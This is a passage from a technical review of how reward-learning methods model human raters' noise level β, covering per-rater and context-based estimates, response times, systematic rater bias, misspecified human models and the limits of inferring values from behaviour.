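Without ψ₀, multiplying γ by c and dividing θ by c would change nothing. If ψ₀ is a constant 1, it sets β to 1 for a reference person whose other features are all zero. This is only a choice of units, as long as that person is better than chance. Any other ψ₀ is a stronger assumption, because it requires a particular characteristic to raise β.

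### Results on language model data

Liu, Lu and Sun applied the method to comparisons from PRISM, using answer features from a 1.3-billion-parameter language model. They set ψ₀ to the first entry in the list of teacher characteristics, which is probably a gender category because their description of the list begins with gender. If that characteristic had no effect on β, no choice of units would make the model correct. If it lowered β, the exact fit would reverse the signs of the reward and of every β.

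They report 12 other effects. Compared with a baseline group, β was higher by 0.188 for people aged 35 to 44 and by 0.283 for those aged 55 to 64. It was higher by 0.203 for people somewhat familiar with language models, by 0.158 for people in the US, and by only 0.009 for fluent English speakers. It was lower by 0.079 for people unsure whether they had used a language model directly. All these effects were statistically significant.

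The fit implies that the first characteristic, with its coefficient of 1, matters at least 3.5 times as much as any of these. That is hard to believe of a gender category, so the overall scale may be poorly determined. The intervals, many only about 0.01 wide, are probably too narrow. They assume independent comparisons, but the PRISM annotators scored several answers to each prompt, and the six pairs that four scores give are far from independent.

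The effects may also reflect differences in taste. The model has a single reward for everyone, so a group whose preferences are closer to the pooled reward will seem more rational.

In the first of two applications of the reward intervals, Liu, Lu and Sun compared two models' answers to 805 prompts and called a pair a tie if the interval for the difference in reward included zero. One model had a win rate of 50.4%, so its wins exceeded its losses by six. For one pair of film reviews, the estimated difference was 0.02, with an interval from −1.14 to 1.18. They present the comparison as an illustration and do not claim either model is better.

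The second application generates N answers and picks the one whose reward has the highest lower confidence bound, rather than the one with the highest estimated reward. A separate reward model gave the cautious choice a higher score in 17 of 20 comparisons. For the plain version of the method, the gains were between 0.7% and 2.2%. The cautious and ordinary choices used the same learned reward, so the gains support taking uncertainty into account but do not show that estimating β improved the learned reward.

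### Priors and per-person corrections

Shen and colleagues estimate one user's reward weights and noise level with Bayesian inference. Their prior treats all the known reward functions alike and gives β a median of 0.5 and a 95% probability of being between about 0.07 and 3.6. They draw samples from the joint posterior and average over β, so their estimate of the weights reflects uncertainty about the noise.

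With 100 comparisons from each simulated user, the adapted models beat an equal-weight model in 91.7% of decided cases for radiology summaries, 77.1% for image captions and 64.3% for stories. The priors made the estimated weights more stable between samples of feedback, but a maximum-likelihood fit without them often produced outputs that the simulated users liked better.

The nominal 90% intervals contained the true value 88.9% of the time on average with 10 comparisons and 89.2% with 25. But these intervals are for β times each weight, a product that can be estimated directly from choices, and the simulated data followed the model's own prior. The method also normalises the differences between outputs, so it treats two answers that differ slightly as being as easy to tell apart as two that differ greatly in the same proportions. Its β therefore cannot describe errors that become rarer as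 the difference grows.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, uses numerical ratings and corrects for each rater after training the reward model. The method predicts a rater's score on a scale from 0 to 100 as a slope times the learned reward, plus an offset. Many raters give only a few scores, so it pulls each estimated slope towards the population average with weight

ω = variance between raters / (variance between raters + sampling variance).

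If the variance between raters is 4 and a rater's sampling variance is 12, ω is 0.25. An estimated slope of 10 then becomes 7 when the population average is 6. The method treats offsets the same way.

For 1,394 PRISM participants, the typical error in predicting held-out scores was 25.52 points when everyone shared one slope and offset. Fitting each person separately reduced it to 23.73, and adding shrinkage reduced it to 23.33, which is 8.58% below the shared fit. The reduction on PluriHarms was 9.66%. On another dataset, however, the correction made predictions worse for two of three Llama-type models.

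A rater's slope is not exactly equivalent to β, because a rater who doubles both the slope and the random error in their scores uses more of the scale but ranks answers no more reliably. Raj also reports that the larger part of the improvement came from the offsets, which describe how generous a rater is and are unrelated to noise levels, and that this part persisted even after the rewards were shuffled.

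Raj also proves that the correction leaves every ranking of answers unchanged as long as the slopes are positive, so it cannot fix a ranking that the pooled reward model got wrong. Accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with or without shrinkage.

The results also cast doubt on predicting β from demographics. Of six characteristics, only gender had a significant relationship with the raters' slopes or offsets after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in offsets. Ghafouri and colleagues found no characteristic that predicted inconsistency. Neither analysis measured β, so they do not directly contradict Liu, Lu and Sun, but both suggest that individuals within a group differ from each other much more than groups do.

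### A separate scale for each comparison

The factor τ that Hong and colleagues learn for each comparison might look like a noise level for every judgment. Their loss for a pair with learned gap g is

−τ ln σ(g/τ) + ρτ,

where ρ is a setting the developer tunes. The best τ depends only on the learned gap, since the formula contains nothing else about the pair. It adds no information about the teacher, and the method amounts to a different loss function for the reward.

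Hong and colleagues say that τ is not a temperature, since it is larger for clearer preferences. On a simulated walking task, τ rose with the true reward gap, and about 60% of the factors reached the upper limit. In a test on summaries, τ rose with the annotators' stated confidence.

On three simulated robot tasks, the method raised the best policy's return by 6%, 9% and 28%. It still did better when the researchers chose the reward model by its accuracy on comparisons, scoring 1,135 against 745 on the hopping task, for example. The method improved training, but a developer cannot use τ to find out which teachers are reliable.

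### Response times as a second signal

People usually decide faster when they have a clear preference. *ResponseRank* (2025) reviews psychological evidence for this link, along with its complications. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a standard model in which evidence for one answer builds up at a rate equal to the reward gap, with random noise added. The person chooses when the total reaches a threshold a in favour of one answer or the other. This gives

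P(A over B) = σ(2aΔ) and average time = a tanh(aΔ)/Δ.

The choice formula is a Boltzmann model with β = 2a, so a more cautious person, who waits for more evidence, makes fewer mistakes.

The time people take to choose can distinguish cases that their choices alone cannot. One person with a = 1 faces a gap of Δ = 1, and another with a = 2 faces a gap of Δ = 0.5. Both pick the better answer 88% of the time, but the first takes 0.76 units of time on average and the second takes 3.05. If A counts as +1 and B as −1, the average choice divided by the average time equals Δ/a. This ratio and the log-odds of the choice, 2aΔ, together determine both Δ and a.

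This does not completely remove the scale ambiguity. The model fixes the size of the random noise and assumes that everyone gathers evidence at a rate equal to the gap. Someone who gathers evidence twice as fast would produce the same choices and response times as someone facing a gap twice as large. Response times can therefore separate caution from the size of the gap, but separating skill from the size of the gap still requires a reference teacher or another choice of units.

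Sawarni and colleagues go further and set a to 1 for everyone in their main analysis. If a is unknown but the same for everyone, their method learns Δ/a, which is again only a change of units. If a differs between people, the assumption can make the estimates wrong. For a cautious person with a = 2 and a true gap of 1, the estimated gap is 0.5 when based on time and 2 when based on choices alone.

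Response times also make estimation more efficient, especially for large gaps, where mistakes are too rare to provide much information. The table shows how many comparisons of one pair are needed for a standard error of 0.1, calculated from their variance formulas with a = 1.

| True gap | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 238 | 131 |
| 3 | 10,100 | 301 |
| 5 | 551,000 | 500 |

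To get this benefit, the learner needs an estimate t of the average time for each question, and an error in t would normally bias the reward. Sawarni and colleagues use a preliminary reward estimate r₀ and minimise

(Y − (T − t)r₀ − r × t)²,

where Y is the choice, coded as +1 or −1, T is the observed time and r is the gap to learn. The middle term cancels the first-order effect of small errors in t and r₀.

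The times must also exclude reading, which may take much longer than the decision itself if the answers are long. Small errors in the assumed reading time have only a second-order effect, but reading time varies with the text. Sawarni and colleagues tested the method on synthetic and semi-synthetic data, including choices between images, for which it is more reasonable to assume a constant reading time. Their work extends *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), in which the system chooses the questions.

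*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies a model that infers a new person's reward from examples in its prompt. It proves that such a model cannot adapt to every unseen reward from choices alone, and that adding response times removes this limitation. The paper sets everyone's threshold to ½, which is the same as assuming β = 1.

### What each method needs

| Method | Data needed besides the choices | What fixes the unit | What it says about noise |
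|---|---|---|---|
| Separate βs (Jin and colleagues) | Teacher identities and links between teachers | One β or the average β set to 1 | Ratios between teachers' βs |
| β from context (Liu, Lu and Sun) | Teacher characteristics | Known baseline term | How β varies with characteristics |
| Bayesian weights (Shen and colleagues) | Scores from known reward functions | Weights that sum to 1 | One user's β, for rescaled gaps |
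| Shrinkage (Raj) | Teacher identities and numerical ratings | The rating scale | How each person uses the scale |
| Adaptive scaling (Hong and colleagues) | None | Limits and a penalty set by hand | Nothing about the teacher |
| Response times (Sawarni and colleagues) | Decision times without reading time | Fixed noise in the evidence | Caution, if the fit does not fix it |

If a dataset lists only a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, adaptive scaling is the only one of these methods a developer can use, and it does not estimate β. Anonymous teacher IDs and response times are easy to record during collection, but a developer usually cannot reconstruct them afterwards.

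## When human error is not random noise

Most of the calculations so far assume that teachers follow the Boltzmann model, in which mistakes are random. But people can also make the same mistake every time, or disagree about what a good answer is. Fitting β combines random mistakes, repeated mistakes and disagreements into one number.

### Three ways to reach 70% agreement

Suppose a developer wants accurate answers. In every pair, the more accurate answer is better by 1, and the teachers pick it 70% of the time. The Boltzmann model then gives β = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. At least three different groups of teachers could produce this figure:

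- Random slips: every teacher wants accuracy but picks the wrong answer 30% of the time, on any pair.
- Systematic bias: every teacher wants accuracy but always picks the longer answer, which is the more accurate one in 70% of pairs.
- Disagreement: 70% of teachers want accuracy and always choose it. The other 30% want a friendly tone and always choose the friendlier answer, which is the less accurate one in every pair.

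Repeating the questions would tell these groups apart.

| Cause | Choices that match the developer's standard | Same person agrees with themselves | Two people agree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Systematic bias | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Disagreement | 70% | 100% | 58% |

If teachers' errors are random slips, asking 100 more teachers about each pair of answers makes the majority almost always right. But if every teacher favours long answers, the additional labels repeat the same mistakes, and a reward model that can detect length will learn to reward it.

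A small bias in raters' choices can become a large one in the trained policy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers raters whose current state tilts their choices in one direction. People working under the same conditions may share that state. In the paper's example, the bias raises the probability of choosing one of two equally good answers from 0.50 to 0.53. A reward model fitted to these choices with β̂ = 1 learns a reward gap of ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12, between the answers. Another β̂ would change the size of this false gap but not remove it. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, training on the 0.12 gap with a KL coefficient of 0.05 would produce a policy that favours one answer by 11 to 1.

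A lower error rate therefore does not guarantee a better result. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated three annotators who recorded side effects in a drug trial. One made random errors, which pulled the estimated effect of the drug towards zero, to 0.62. The other two were more accurate overall, but one missed side effects mainly in the treated group, which gave an estimate of 0.37, and the other missed them mainly in the control group, which gave 1.43. Both estimates were further from the truth than the one from random errors.

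Disagreement among teachers causes a different problem, because no single reward is correct for everyone. With β̂ = 0.85, the system learns that the accurate answer is better by 1. At a KL coefficient of 0.2, the policy then gives that answer 148 times as often as the friendly one. If the teachers' errors were random slips, this would suit all of them. If they disagree, the system has treated the values of 30% of them as mistakes, and those teachers almost never get the answer they want.

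Comparisons may not show what the groups want. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying the types of annotator in a mixed population requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise choices. For example, if half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, or if everyone guesses. Full rankings would separate these cases, since the first population never ranks B first and the second never ranks A first. Recording who made each choice would also separate them if each person judged all three pairs.

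### Fitting β to biased teachers

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether a fitted β can compensate for systematic bias. Their simulated teachers made Boltzmann choices with β = 1, but based them on distorted estimates of future reward. Short-sighted teachers gave too little weight to later rewards. Others overweighted extremes, judging a path partly by its best moment instead of its total. Optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and pessimists underestimated it. If two outcomes worth 1 and 0 are equally likely, a teacher with an optimism setting of 2 gives the better one an 88% chance.

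With demonstrations, fitting β led to lower regret than the default of β̂ = 1 for short-sightedness and attention to extremes. It did not help with optimism, where regret rose as the bias grew stronger. Even where fitting helped, regret was often still much higher than for a system that knew the true bias.

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated teachers who were both short-sighted and drawn to extremes. Average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with the true model of both biases. The standard errors were between 0.08 and 0.12, so if the runs were independent, the fitted β's advantage over the default was about 1.8 standard errors. The difference between the fitted β and the true model is too small to be good evidence that the true model does better.

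Fitting β probably helps because biased demonstrations often contradict the true reward, and a lower β̂ makes the system rely on them less. It cannot correct the direction of the bias, because with any positive β̂ the system still treats a choice of A over B as evidence that A is better, even if the teacher chose A only because it was longer. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* criticises earlier work for fitting β to a whole scenario instead of to the specific judgment. A separate β̂ for each judgment could reduce the influence of suspect ones, but the developer would need some way to identify them.

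To find out when fitting fails, Ghosal and colleagues compared each biased teacher's behaviour with that of Boltzmann teachers who had other rewards, assuming unlimited data. They measured how far apart the behaviours were by KL divergence. The comparison suggests two ways in which fitting can fail, besides the problem that the best β̂ for an optimist varies from one reward to another:

- No reward fits. For very strong optimism or pessimism, the divergence was high for every candidate reward.
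- Every reward fits. For extremely short-sighted teachers, the divergence was close to zero, yet the fitted system did worse than one that knew the bias. The candidate rewards explained the behaviour about equally well, so nothing singled out the true one.

A good fit is therefore not evidence that the system has learned the right reward. The true reward would have to fit clearly better than the alternatives, and a developer cannot check this without knowing the true reward.

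*Human irrationality* (2021) found that a teacher's irrationality did much more harm when the system wrongly assumed a Boltzmann teacher than when it knew the type of irrationality. In one example, a person who can see only a few steps ahead walks to a small reward at the bottom of a grid because a larger one at the top is out of sight. A system that assumes a Boltzmann teacher concludes that the reward at the top cannot be much larger. These tests fixed β̂ at 10, so they do not show how much of the harm a fitted β would have avoided.

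### How much damage a slightly wrong model can do

No model of human behaviour is exact, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan prove a pessimistic and an optimistic result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

The pessimistic result applies when actions can take any value in a continuous range, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a teacher whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true reward is far from the one the system infers. For example, suppose a teacher picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward depends on an unknown parameter θ. A high θ rewards high numbers and a low θ rewards low ones. The system sees a single choice, at 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. The real teacher follows the assumed model except when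 θ is almost 0, in which case numbers in a tiny interval around 1 become a billion times as likely as the model predicts. A system with the correct model of this teacher would infer from the same choice that θ is almost 0.

The two models are still close, because the interval can be as narrow as necessary. If it is a trillionth wide, the teacher picks a number inside it less than once in 1,000 choices, and the KL divergence between the teacher and the model is about 0.01. The construction is contrived, because it places the teacher's odd behaviour exactly where the data are and relies on a choice that the teacher hardly ever makes. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan consider such a case unlikely in practice.

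Their optimistic result requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as the reward parameters change, by at least some amount c > 0. This rules out an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises and then more attractive again. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most

(2/c) × KL divergence between the teacher's behaviour and the assumed model.

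If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.02, the squared error is at most 0.08 and the error itself at most about 0.28.

With ample data, the system picks the reward that fits best under its assumed model, so that reward fits at least as well as the true one. No reward can fit better than the teacher's actual choice probabilities, and the true reward fits worse than they do by exactly the KL divergence. The learned reward therefore fits better than the true one by at most this divergence, and the curvature ensures that a small advantage in fit means a small distance between rewards. This argument needs the curvature only in the assumed model, which the developer chooses, whereas Hong, Bhatia and Dragan also require it of the teacher's behaviour.

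The condition can fail in ordinary settings. Their example is a three-by-three grid where moving up is the best action when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The bound limits the absolute error, so it offers little protection when the true gaps between rewards are small. An error of 0.28 can reverse the order of two answers whose rewards differ by 0.1. This may partly explain why Skalse and Abate, who measure errors without regard to scale, are more pessimistic about small mistakes in the model.

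Hong, Bhatia and Dragan also derive limits on the divergence for particular biases, but the limits are very loose. In their gridworlds, the agent has five possible actions, the highest reward is 3 and the correct discount factor is 0.98. For a short-sighted teacher with a discount factor of 0.9, the formula allows a divergence of up to 1,200, which is too high to be useful for a parameter between 1 and 4.

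In experiments with three gridworlds, teachers were either short-sighted or underestimated the 30% chance that a move would go in the wrong direction. In a spacecraft-landing game, simulated teachers misjudged the engines or were still learning to play. In all these tests, a small divergence went with a small error in the learned reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan then trained a model to imitate ten people playing the landing game. These players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they reached the landing pad. As the researchers moved the system's assumed model of the player from near-optimal play towards this imitation, the system inferred the pad's position more accurately. The result is encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number to infer, and the researchers knew which changes would make the model more accurate. A developer refining a model of human judgment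 usually doesn't know this.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

An obvious alternative is to learn the teacher's biases from the same data as the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this is impossible without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skills and biases. A teacher who always picks the longer answer could fit any of these descriptions:

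| What the teacher values | How the teacher chooses | What the system should write |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Picks what they like | Long answers |
| Brevity | Picks what they dislike | Short answers |
| Nothing in particular | Picks the longer answer out of habit | Anything |
| Accuracy | Mistakes length for accuracy | Accurate answers |

The argument has five steps:

1. The system observes only behaviour, which is the joint result of the planner and the reward.
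2. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects them. A planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour is enough. Observation therefore rules out no reward at all, even if the system knows what the person would do in every situation.
3. A preference for simple explanations might seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that explains the behaviour can also generate it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But some absurd pairs are almost that simple. One combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero everywhere. Another gives the person a reward of 1 for whatever they do and assumes they always maximise it.
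4. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a person's true reward from its exact opposite.
5. The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify the strength of each bias, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. It also depends on judgments about rationality that vary between cultures and individuals.

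Steps 1 and 2 follow almost directly from the definitions. Steps 3 and 4 assume a reasonable programming language, since an artificial one could make any explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann present step 5 as a conjecture and support it with examples instead of a proof. The conclusion does not depend on step 5, because even if the reasonable explanation were as simple as the absurd ones, a preference for simplicity would not select it, and step 4 would still leave its opposite as a rival. They also considered measures that count a program's running time as well as its length, but these did not solve the problem.

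Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this is "no reason for despair". People routinely judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and they often agree. They must therefore share assumptions that do not come from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Looking inside the decision process could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who may want to win money or to flatter her opponent by losing. The same bet could serve either aim, but we could tell which one she had if we knew whether she based the bet on her cards or on her opponent's behaviour. Even if we could see her thinking, we would have to know which parts of it represented the cards.

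Modest assumptions can rule out several explanations in the table. Assuming that teachers choose the better answer more often than not rules out brevity and indifference. Telling teachers to judge accuracy, and assuming that they try to, also rules out a preference for length. The calibration tasks described earlier depend on a similar assumption, that people adopt the reward shown on the screen.

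The scale ambiguity of β is a mild case of the same problem. A Boltzmann teacher's β is a very simple planner, and rescaling the reward can offset any change in it. Rescaling by a positive factor is harmless in that it preserves the order of preferences, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out. A negative factor reverses the signs of both the reward and β, as in step 4. At β = 0, the teacher ignores the reward entirely, as in step 3. Setting β̂ to 1 therefore chooses a unit for the reward and also assumes that people tend to choose what they value.

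### Whether to keep the Boltzmann model

The Boltzmann model makes this assumption with a single parameter, covers many kinds of feedback, and is easy to fit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes it as widely used and useful in practice but notes that it has critics. Ghosal and colleagues' experiments show that fitting β can reduce the harm even when the teacher does not follow the model.

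Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that the Boltzmann model is too simple for real applications and that models of human feedback should be personal, contextual and dynamic. An expert may be able to demonstrate a task that a novice can only evaluate, a doctor may check a system's output more carefully than someone using a phone assistant, and anyone's knowledge and motivation can change during a session. A β that varies by person and topic, as in the models described earlier, captures some of this variation, but it still describes only how random the choices are. Lindner and El-Assady propose research questions rather than a replacement model, and they concede that more realistic models will probably make learning harder. Ghosal and colleagues also caution against treating all human behaviour as Boltzmann choices, especially where safety is at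 stake.

More recent experiments identify teachers' beliefs about the system and its surroundings as a source of error. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, use the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A teacher who expects the trained car to drive perfectly may prefer the cliff road, which is a dangerous preference to teach a car that will drive imperfectly. In their model, the Boltzmann formula still applies, but the teacher judges each action by how well it would turn out if the agent then behaved as the teacher expects.

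In one experiment, 138 people, in three groups of 46, compared videos of a self-driving car. People who had first watched the car crash chose the cautious option more often than people who had watched it drive well (p = 0.015). Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis included only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary annotation.

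In a separate simulation, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often an agent moved at random. Training on the judgments of teachers who knew the true rate usually, but not always, produced the best policy. When half the moves were random, these teachers' judgments led to an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for teachers who expected no random moves. When only 10% of moves were random, teachers who expected none did better, with an average return of 3.1 compared with 1.5 for those who knew the true rate.

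Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, studied how people's beliefs about the environment affect their feedback. They asked 211 people to help plan an elf's route past a series of holes to a cookie. The goal was the same for everyone, but some read that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery. People who believed the ground was slippery favoured routes further from the holes. By changing people's beliefs, the instructions shifted feedback by an average of 0.46 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.65). The instructions also had an effect that the measured beliefs did not explain, perhaps because some participants did what the text seemed to suggest.

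Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference in this effect between comparisons, corrections and stop commands. Ghosal and colleagues had suggested avoiding such errors by asking teachers to compare completed paths, so that they do not need to predict what will happen. The finding is compatible with that suggestion, because Shaheen and colleagues' participants compared plans and never saw the elf walk. But it shows that comparisons do not prevent these errors if the teacher has to imagine the outcome.

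A false belief can produce errors that no positive β describes. Suppose a short route is safe and worth 9 and a long one is worth 7, but the teacher wrongly believes that the short route carries a 10% risk of a fall worth −100. The teacher then values the short route at 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 100 = −1.9 and, with β = 1, almost always picks the long one. A system that assumes the teacher knows the short route is safe will infer that the teacher dislikes short routes.

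Two papers disagree about whether the Boltzmann model describes people with limited time and attention. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) says it does not, because a perfect Boltzmann chooser would need to know the exact value of every option. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) instead derives β by assuming that teachers decide how much information to gather before they choose. β is then the inverse of the effort needed to gather an additional unit of information, so someone who finds legal answers tiring to check has a lower β for them.

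Both views have some merit, because the usual theory of costly attention gives the plain Boltzmann formula only when neither option seems better in advance. Otherwise, people also rely on their expectations about which option is better. If they pick the longer answer 70% of the time overall, then under the theory their log-odds of choosing it are 0.85 higher in every comparison than the plain formula gives. Limited attention therefore causes a systematic bias as well as random slips, and β accounts only for the slips.

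*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) proposes a replacement for the standard Boltzmann model that allows for consistent mistakes. It applies the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead of separate choices. In this model, a person who makes a mistake once is likely to make it again, and a system can adapt to that person within a short episode. The new model predicted human behaviour better than the standard one. The paper argues that if the standard model cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known, it cannot recover the correct reward from behaviour alone. This claim is too strong, since a Boltzmann learner with ample data can still identify the best policies whenever the teacher takes the best actions most often. The paper leaves for future work whether its better predictions lead to better learned rewards.
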